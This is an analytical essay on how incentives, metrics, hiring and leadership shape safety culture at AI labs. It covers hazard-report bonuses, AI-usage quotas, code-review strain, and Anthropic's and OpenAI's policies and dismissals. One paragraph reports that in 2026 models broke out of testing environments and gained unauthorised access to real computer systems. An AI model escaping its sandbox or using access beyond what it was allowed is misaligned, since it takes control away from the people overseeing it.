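The trouble is that it pays only when things go wrong. Suppose that the bonus is $5,000, that a careful report takes a day, which the engineer values at $600, and that a vague one takes ten minutes:

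| Report | Cost to the engineer | Chance that the failure occurs | Expected bonus | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and nobody acts on it | $600 | 20% | $1,000 | +$400 |
| Careful, and the team fixes the fault | $600 | 2% | $100 | −$500 |
| Careful, about a rare disaster | $600 | 1% | $50 | −$550 |
| Vague | $12.50 | 10% | $500 | +$487.50 |

An engineer who cared only about money would write many vague reports, since a warning like "the model may give bad medical advice" will probably come true sooner or later. The same engineer would lose money on a report that led to a repair, and would ignore rare disasters. The bonus would have to exceed $60,000 to make the third report worthwhile. In the worst case, someone could introduce a fault, report it and wait for the bonus.

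Most engineers are not like this, but a few changes would make the scheme safer. The company could pay as soon as a tester confirms that the hazard exists, whether or not it has harmed anyone, so that reporters would no longer lose the bonus if the hazard were repaired. When Martelaro and colleagues mention the scheme a second time, they describe it as rewarding hazards that are "later identified", which could include hazards confirmed in this way. The company could also require each report to state what would trigger the failure and how to test for it, which would exclude most vague reports. It would pay nothing for faults that the reporter had introduced.

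Such a bonus will never work well for rare disasters that no test can reproduce, and a manager would have to judge the quality of the reasoning instead. The document would still be a useful record, because once an engineer has described a hazard in writing, managers cannot easily claim that nobody knew about it. Some companies may dislike the scheme for that reason, since the researchers also heard that organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards to avoid blame.

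## Targets for AI use and coding output

In 2025 and 2026, technology companies began to include employees' use of AI in performance reviews. This is a good test of how fast a new review criterion can change what developers do, because companies can log how often people use AI tools and see the effect within weeks.

### AI use enters the performance review

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Ring, Amazon's home security business, had started requiring candidates for promotion to describe how they had used AI to improve efficiency or customer experience, and to give examples of AI projects and their results. The rule did not cover the rest of Amazon. TechSpot's *Like an assembly line* reported that engineers there said AI was optional in theory, but they needed it to meet output goals that affected their reviews.

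In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation from 2026. The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025) reported that it would not count in the 2025 reviews, but that the company already encouraged people to list their AI achievements in their self-assessments. HR Grapevine's *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards* (2026) reported that leaders at a company-wide meeting in January 2026 linked ratings and bonuses to evidence of what people had produced with AI. Meta dropped the part of the policy that measured usage in September 2026.

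Shopify, which makes software for online shops, used its performance reviews to ask about employees' use of AI. Its chief executive later said that colleagues' ratings of one another on this "didn't matter", and that the question itself can give a company a reputation to live up to (Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO*). If that is right, the question worked by setting a social expectation, and Microsoft's question about security may work the same way. Such questions will probably work less well once staff hear that nobody uses the answers.

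### Rankings and how people climbed them

Tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write, are the easiest thing to count, and companies usually pay by the token. One Meta employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth more than $1.4 million at list price, though nobody has published what Meta paid. The ranking closed two days after the press reported it. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) noted that neither Zuckerberg nor Andrew Bosworth, who had urged engineers to use AI without limits, made the top 250.

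Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored staff on their activity on the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees ran AI agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their rank, and Amazon had to pay for the computing. This is called "tokenmaxxing", which *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) defines as maximising AI use to impress managers and co-workers. Amazon shut the ranking down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. Employees had gamed it anyway, so staff may chase a metric even when it does not affect their pay.

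McEachran (2026) reported in *Faking it* that some workers also exaggerate their AI skills because they fear losing their jobs. Meta cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May 2026, and 26 employees have sued, alleging that the company considered token use when choosing whom to dismiss and kept counting it while people were on sick or maternity leave. A lab that kept counting safety reports during sick leave would likewise penalise anyone who had been ill.

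### A quota with fines

Press stories show that gaming happens but not how common it is. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures it at a large Chinese medical-device company, using the text of every query that employees sent to the company's AI assistant.

The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025. By the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated ones. The share who had used the assistant rose quickly, to 46% a month later and 59% by the end of June, but about two in five had still not sent a single query.

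Much of the activity was for show. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers classified 31% of queries as repeated or unrelated to work, using an AI model that mostly agreed with human readers.

In July headquarters halved the quota after complaints that it took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others as a guideline, so 19 branches switched at once, others followed later and 15 kept the old quota all year. This uneven adoption gave the researchers a comparison group, which Microsoft and Facebook lacked. Employees in branches that switched sent about 29 fewer queries a month, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. The fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance.

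Sales staff in those branches also sold about 7% more. That seems a lot for saving about an hour a month (29 queries at two minutes each). The estimate comes from only eight branches, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 14%. The evidence on the queries is much stronger.

### Why employers count usage anyway

Amazon would rather judge people by long-term results, but these arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends, so it has sometimes used tokens, adoption of AI tools and numbers of code changes instead. It explained this in a memo to its software engineers, published with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Amazon called these measures "deeply flawed" but said they had tracked the results that matter and would probably continue to do so for some time.

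Even if the correlation is real, it may be a poor guide. Strong teams may both adopt new tools early and deliver more, in which case pushing a weak team to use more tokens would not make it strong. Goodhart's law also implies that the correlation will weaken if people start to treat token use as a goal. Amazon trusts its engineers' sense of ownership to prevent this, but its recent experience with KiroRank is a reason to doubt that it will.

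The memo also told engineers to treat a case where AI doesn't help as a finding rather than a failure, and to explain it to their manager. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo does not say whether formal reviews or promotions use the metrics. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and an engineer who knows about that target may hesitate to report that AI didn't help.

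Stoller (2026) reported in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades its staff on AI but gives no credit for time saved. This at least removes an incentive for staff to make up time savings.

### An order to double output

Some employers set targets for the work itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. It paid for AI coding tools without limits, so conditions for meeting the target were about as favourable as they could be.

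The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

He and colleagues checked whether developers had cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but found that submissions had become larger. The median submission grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. AI may write wordier code, so these results don't prove that the extra work was worthwhile, but the increase does not look like what happened under the medical-device company's quota.

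### Who checked the extra code

The company's total volume of submissions grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to get through. Applying He and colleagues' percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 submissions the company used to receive:

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
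|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Software reviewed much of that code, and the share of submissions with automated reviews rose from about 19% before the change to 84% at the end.

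The share of submissions that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, developers only reverse a change after somebody has noticed a problem, and the study had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain. The number of reversals per developer rose by about 40% at April 2026 levels of AI use, although total submissions rose faster. If each faulty change can do harm, the number of reversals matters as well as the share.

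### Was it the order or the tools?

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same month. Because developers started at different times, this comparison gives a reasonable estimate of the tools' effect on output. It cannot isolate the effect of the order, which reached everybody at once. Claude Code, which soon became the dominant AI tool, arrived at about the same time as the order, and three stronger models followed within nine months.

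After allowing for AI use, output was only about 10% higher once the order was in force. This could understate the order's effect, because it prompted many developers to try the tools, and their gains are counted as an effect of the tools. But many of them might have started anyway, as some colleagues had months earlier. The effect of the tools is also uncertain, since developers chose when to start and how much to use them. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but the figure could be as high as 2.09 if AI also caused the rise that all developers shared.

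The company could have separated the effect of the target from that of the tools by giving all its teams the tools and a randomly chosen half the target. The study also used records of code and AI use, not ratings or pay, so it does not show whether anyone's review changed. Other employers attached more serious consequences to AI use. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools.

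### More code, few more releases

Doubling the number of code changes need not double what users get. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, activity grew as follows:

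| Measure | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. This gap can arise without anyone cheating, because someone still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and prepare the release, and AI sped up those steps much less.

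Demirer and colleagues estimate how poorly extra code substitutes for this human effort, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution, which they put at 0.25. A simplified version of their model has one stage, in which code (c) and human effort (h) start at 1 and matter equally:

output = (½·c⁻³ + ½·h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code could not raise it by more than 26%. Before AI, 20% more human effort would have raised output by 8%. With code at 2.8, the same extra effort raises it by 19%. AI has therefore made careful human work more valuable, and a company that pays for code volume is rewarding something it already has plenty of.

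The release figures are limited because one release may contain more improvements than it used to, and the data exclude most software that companies write for their own use. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps with no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

### Do output targets leave less time for checking?

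*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review did not find it easier to keep up. One company, StrongDM, told its AI agents that people must not review the code. Scientific American reported that engineers sometimes end up finishing work that a co-worker produced with AI. The co-worker's output count rises, but no metric records the time the engineer spent finishing the work.

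*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Wordier code would lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful, though it explains less of the fall for code that people wrote themselves.

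Output targets probably make this worse, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Few of those 224 organisations are likely to have ordered their staff to double output, so the ease of producing code with AI may be enough on its own to overwhelm reviewers. None of these studies measured how long people spent checking or how many serious faults they missed. Automated reviewers may also catch faults that tired people overlook. But a target clearly gives managers a reason not to slow down when reviewers fall behind. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the official measure of success included the extra code but not the change in who checked it.

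He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Coverage is easy to fake, however, because a reviewer can approve a change in seconds without reading it. A lab would do better to pick a few approved changes at random and ask the reviewers to explain what could go wrong with them.

### From counting to judgement

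The medical-device company got about a third of its staff to try a new tool within a month. A frontier lab could probably get people to fill in a safety form as quickly. But the quota only set how many questions employees should ask, and gave them no help in judging which were worth asking. Deciding whether a strange test result deserves a week's investigation is harder still, and no company in these studies tried to reward that kind of judgment. If a lab required ten safety concerns a month from each engineer, engineers would file many of them at the last minute to meet the quota.

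A count can still help if a lab treats it as a reason to look more closely. Gong and colleagues detected gaming from totals that clustered at the quota and a rush before the deadline, and a lab could look for both patterns in its own safety records. It could also lower a quota in some teams first and see which records those teams stop producing.

Amazon's memo also advises managers to look at the teams that use AI least and find out why, and to check whether the heaviest users deliver more. A manager might take the same approach to safety by talking to a team that has reported no odd test results all year. There may have been none to find, or the team may have stopped looking, and the manager would learn more about which is true from a conversation than from a quota.

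## Anthropic: hiring for the mission and keeping a culture during growth

If good judgement is too hard to measure, a lab can try to hire people who already want to be careful, and its leaders can show that care matters by how they spend their own time. Anthropic relies heavily on both. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the small community of people who already worried about AI, so the company hardly needed to screen for that worry in its first years. By late 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and a stock market listing.

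### Seven values

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven values. The company describes one of them, "Put the mission first", as "the final arbiter in our decisions". In others, it tells staff to make rival developers compete on safety, to keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in view, to prefer simple solutions and to assume good intentions when they disagree.

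Parts of the list could affect what people do. Anthropic tells each employee that they are not a bystander, and that if something urgent needs doing, they are probably the right person to do it. An engineer who notices an odd result in another team's test could take that as permission to intervene. But most of the list is too general to settle an argument about a launch. Two engineers could both put the mission first, yet one could argue for holding a model back until the tests are finished and the other for releasing it before a less careful competitor releases something similar.

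The page describes benefits and interviews in some detail but gives no criteria for performance reviews or promotion. Anthropic does not appear to have published criteria elsewhere that mention safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers get worse ratings for delaying a launch. Google and Microsoft have at least let some of their criteria become public.

### If the stock fell to zero

Anthropic interviews candidates about culture as well as skills. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites an Axios report that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company one day gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was reportedly worried that the money on offer would make it harder to keep people who cared about the mission.

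The question can reveal that some candidates have never considered that safety might cost them money. Others will give a fluent first answer but struggle when the interviewer asks which risks would justify closing the company, or who should decide. The question may also put off a few people who only want to get rich, and everyone else learns from it what the company wants them to think it would do.

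The question is a weak test of sincerity because the right answer is obvious and giving it requires no sacrifice. The press has published the question, and according to Fore, some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. A staff software engineer at Anthropic earns a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares, so candidates have a lot to gain from a convincing performance.

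Suppose that 40 of every 100 candidates really would accept the loss, and that 38 of those 40 give an answer the interviewer likes. How much the question helps then depends on how many of the other 60 can fake it:

| Uncommitted candidates who give a convincing answer | Committed people among those who pass |
|---|---|
| 30% | 68% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 95% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the interview does not raise the share of committed people above the 40% already found among the candidates. The numbers are invented, but the proportion of candidates who can fake an answer must rise as more people hear about the question.

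One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers, that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They wanted to do good while building a business that could last. Rejecting someone for this would be a mistake. Telling a powerful person something unwelcome is close to what a lab needs from an engineer who has found a problem. A company that turns such people away will hire more people who say what managers want to hear.

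Past conduct is harder to fake. An interviewer could ask about a time when the candidate delayed a project, reported their own mistake or turned down better-paid work, and then check the story with a former colleague. Such questions would also be closer to the job, because someone who would sincerely give up a fortune to prevent a catastrophe might still not bother to rerun a tedious test.

### A third of the chief executive's time

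In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture was good. He said that with 2,500 people in the company, he could no longer follow every detail of its models and products.

Much of this effort goes into talking to the whole company. Every two weeks Amodei speaks to staff from a three- or four-page document about the company, its models, the industry and world politics, and then takes questions. A large share of employees attend in person or by video. He also writes often in an internal chat channel, partly to respond to worries raised in staff surveys. He said he wants a reputation for telling employees the truth and admitting problems, so that they don't have to decode corporate language passed down through six layers of management.

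This is the sort of visible commitment that the IAEA's advisers wanted from the managers of nuclear plants. It also takes up much of the chief executive's time, which is among the company's scarcest resources. If he works 60 hours a week, 40% of that time comes to about 35 seconds per employee per week at a headcount of 2,500, and 16 seconds at 5,300. Amodei can therefore influence most people only through talks and through their managers, who write their reviews.

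The talks may well persuade people that their leaders worry about safety. But whether they persuade an engineer to postpone a launch depends on what happened to the last engineer who did. The surveys could show this if they include questions about it, but Anthropic has not published the results.

### How many people work there

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the share prospectus cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The prospectus is the most reliable of the sources that reported a headcount that year. In August, Fore wrote that the company had "more than 2,500" employees, although Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* had already put the number at roughly 5,000 when Anthropic confidentially filed to go public in June. Fore's number matches the one Amodei gave in February and was probably out of date.

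On that reading, the company more than doubled in under eight months. At least 2,800 of its 5,300 employees (53%) had joined since February, and the true share is higher because some people must have left. So most staff had attended at most about 16 of Amodei's fortnightly talks. The mix of recruits was also changing. Of more than 500 vacancies in August, Fore counted about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

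Fast growth is a problem for a culture that depends on imitation. New engineers learn what is normal from whoever sits near them, and in a team that has recently doubled in size, that person may also be new.

### What a delay costs the staff now

Before the listing in November 2026, investors revalued Anthropic only when it raised money or arranged a sale of shares. A three-week delay that fell between two such occasions might never have affected the value of anyone's shares. Now the share price changes publicly every trading day.

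If a delay to a major model lowered the stock price by 2% from its offer level of $83, the average holding of $44 million would lose about $880,000 on paper. Most of that loss might disappear once the model came out, but people who plan to sell soon have less time to wait. A 2% fall just before staff could sell the next 35% of their stock would cost the average employee around $310,000 in cash, close to a year's salary for a staff software engineer.

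At Facebook, the shared reward for social progress was too small to outweigh an engineer's own performance rating. Anthropic employees' shared stake in the company is enormous, which gives them a personal reason to resent any colleague who holds up a launch. The stake matters mostly for the few decisions that can change the share price, such as postponing a release.

Anthropic's share price may also swing too much for employees to notice what being careful costs them, such as a 2% fall. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and nine days later Nolan reported that its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At exactly $1 trillion, a share would cost about $55, and the average employee would have lost more than $20 million on paper since the end of that first day.

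Wealth also makes it easier for employees to object. Anyone with an average holding who sold the permitted 10% at the offer price received about $4.4 million before tax, which makes a poor rating or resigning less frightening. The same money weakens the effect of any bonus the company might offer for safety work, so the company has to rely more on culture. But holdings vary, and someone who joined in September may own very little and still need the next promotion.

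Anthropic's benefits slightly weaken the link between the share price and personal wealth. The company matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, so a 2% fall in the price costs a founder roughly $400 million on paper, or $80 million on the shares they mean to keep. But people who plan to give a fortune to charity still want it to be large, and may feel more comfortable wanting this because the money will go to charity.

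Anthropic also has to keep paying for computing while a release is delayed. It has committed to buying $637 billion of computing, and *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) notes that these contracts include minimum payments however much capacity the company uses. Many of its customers, however, pay by usage and have made no long-term commitment, so they can move their work to a competitor the same week a release slips. Anthropic could still use the computers for research or to run older models, but its managers have a stronger reason to resist a delay than they would if costs fell along with sales.

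### Votes for employees

Outside shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to move faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They could therefore defend an expensive delay as part of their duty.

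Control rests on special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. One belongs to the founders' company and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Another belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a third kind, Class E, which lets them vote "only on certain limited matters".

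*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the limited matters are changes to particular protections. A month before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described the employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

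Giving employees a vote makes careful hiring more valuable, because staff who care about safety could refuse to help the founders override the trust. The vote is also a risk because employees, unlike the trustees, have a financial stake in the company. If safety conflicted with the share price, employees with $44 million each could help outvote the trustees. The vote doesn't give engineers a say over whether next month's model is ready.

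Employees can also influence a company through the possibility that they will leave. Anthropic warned investors that if staff come to feel it is not living up to its values, morale may suffer and people may leave. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not mean that managers are especially worried about this one. But the threat is believable at a lab that hired people for their convictions and competes with richer companies for researchers. It works only if the staff who would leave are hard to replace and know enough about what the company is doing to object in time.

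### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

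According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure on it. He did not accuse his colleagues of indifference. In his view, researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding this alone.

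Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

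At most companies, a senior manager would not respond to a hostile resignation in this way. The response is good evidence that people at Anthropic, at least those as senior as Hubinger, can say alarming things openly, and that many of them mean it. But it does little to show that the worry changes what they do, since Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei largely agreed about the danger and two of them continued the work.

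Anthropic's staff have a sensible reason to continue, since the world may be no safer if careful people stop and careless people don't. But the same argument can excuse almost any decision to proceed, and if everyone at a lab accepts it, they will feel very responsible while the lab behaves much like its rivals. Hiring for the mission makes this more likely, because people who think nobody should build such systems rarely apply. Departures also contribute. Each time someone like Coxon leaves, the remaining staff are, on average, slightly more comfortable with the pace, even if none of them has changed their mind.

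His resignation is better evidence of sincerity than any interview answer, because leaving a job usually means giving up unvested shares. But it reflects one person's judgement about the overall direction of two companies. In what Stanciuc reported, he did not describe a skipped test or a manager who punished someone for speaking up.

### Strain after 5,000 staff

On the day of the listing, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, told an audience at the stock exchange that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

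Nolan's account of the culture, published nine days later, relied on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. Five mostly critical sources are a small sample for a company of this size. The former employees may also remember the early days too fondly, though they would still be better placed than outsiders to notice a change.

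A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". This restates the aim but does not address the former employees' complaint, which is essentially about whether a new engineer in 2026 is as likely to hold back a doubtful result as one hired in 2022.

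The quarrel with outside safety researchers could matter more in the long run. These researchers were once the company's best source of recruits, and some prominent ones have now broken with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. If people with those views stop applying, committed candidates will make up a smaller share of applicants and, as in the example above, a smaller share of those who pass the culture interview.

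### Delays, breaches and objections

What Anthropic has done is better evidence than what its people believe, and a little of it is public. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude, its AI model, by the spring of 2022. It chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). ChatGPT came out that November, so Anthropic may have given up the lead in a huge market. But the founders made that decision when the company was small and private and had few customers to disappoint, so it shows little about how 5,300 people behave under pressure from a public share price.

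Anthropic has also admitted to breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, had been unclear about how staff should record changes to certain tests, and had left out standard techniques that might have produced slightly stronger results from some models. It judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most.

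A three-day delay is trivial, which is partly why the admission is useful. Someone tracked the deadline, someone else did not explain the lapse away, and managers agreed to publish it. But small breaches are the easiest to admit. The policy also provided for anonymous staff reports of suspected breaches. If Anthropic published how many such reports it received each year and how it responded to each, outsiders would learn more about its culture than they can from the values page.

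A more serious test came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. By early September, according to MPR News, Anthropic had also said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. In October it disclosed such incidents again in its prospectus, where a misleading account could have brought legal trouble.

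The incidents count against the company's precautions, though it deserves credit for the pause and the disclosure. But we can't tell from any of this how individuals behaved. An engineer may have spotted the first odd log entry within an hour and reported it at once, or several people may have seen it and said nothing for a week. The public announcement would be much the same in either case, even though the first would reflect well on the culture and the second badly.

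Objections that changed a plan are the hardest to find. Hundreds of employees across the industry signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, and within weeks of Coxon's posts Amodei set out his own plan for a slower pace. He had publicly worried about the same dangers for years, so it is unclear how much the letter or the posts influenced him. Smaller objections that delay a release by two weeks would normally leave no public trace, even if they happened every month.

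### A weaker promise to stop

Anthropic's most visible policy change of 2026, by contrast, was to drop a safety commitment in February. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards, whatever competitors were doing. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a safety roadmap and regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others carried on.

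By October the company was saying something similar to investors. Mowshowitz took its prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would not slow down further unless the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the core of its business plan was using AI to build better AI, with a warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed. Meanwhile, interviewers were asking candidates to imagine the company giving up its ambitions for the sake of safety. Lawyers write a prospectus to protect a company from lawsuits, and they would probably avoid promising to make the stock worthless. But new employees can read the prospectus too, and may well believe it over what they heard in interviews because it carries legal penalties.

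The February change matters to ordinary staff because a fixed rule makes it easier for them to object. A junior engineer needs less courage to point to a written promise to stop than to persuade a director that a particular risk is too high. Anthropic gave up such a rule just as it was hiring thousands of people who had not yet learned its habits.

The new version still has some merit. Staff learn to ignore written rules when those rules include a promise that leaders would abandon under pressure, and withdrawing such a promise openly is better than breaking it. Several times a year, people must also write down what they don't know in risk reports that readers may check. Because leaders made the change, it is evidence of how they weigh competition against caution, but not of whether engineers became more or less careful with their tests.

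### Finding out whether selection works

Anthropic could test more easily than almost anyone whether its culture interview selects careful people. It must have interview scores for thousands of recent hires, so it could compare those who barely passed the interview with those who passed easily, and see which group later reported more odd results or reran more faulty tests. Some interviewers are also bound to be stricter than others. If candidates are assigned to them more or less at random, comparing the hires approved by strict and lenient interviewers would show whether strictness brings in more careful people or only people who perform better in interviews.

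For this the company needs a measure of care that staff can't make look better than it is. It could tell everyone that it occasionally plants harmless faults in evaluation settings, then do so and record who reports them. Many companies similarly test employees with fake phishing emails. If Anthropic hired 700 people before it introduced the stock question and another 700 afterwards, a rise in reporting from 60% to 66% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. It would not prove that the question caused the rise, since the later recruits might differ in other ways or have had better training. If reporting did not rise at all, Anthropic would have good reason to use the interview time for something else.

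## OpenAI: raising concerns and the dismissals of October 2026

Hiring careful people does little for safety if they keep quiet about their concerns. A company's policy may allow staff to object, but staff also watch what happens to colleagues who do. Staff at OpenAI have seen the company tolerate public criticism that few employers would accept, but they have also seen it dismiss three safety researchers who had recently criticized it in public.

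### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. In the same series of posts, he urged remaining staff to "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

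Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, estimated that roughly 30 people had worked on the safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 remained by that August. He told Fortune that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up".

Kokotajlo's exit drew attention to the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. They had to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the sum he gave up would have equalled at least 85% of his family's net worth, The Decoder reported.

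Shares normally reward past work, but under these agreements people could also lose them for speaking out later. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That is some reassurance, but the threat alone may have kept people silent, and outsiders cannot count how many.

After the news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested shares. It dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Later that year it published a policy on raising concerns, which sets out how staff can report problems, including anonymously through a hotline, and forbids retaliation. Such a policy helps someone who has seen wrongdoing more than a researcher who only wants to know what they may tell an outside evaluator.

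OpenAI had also fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that spring for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the company had told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

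### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

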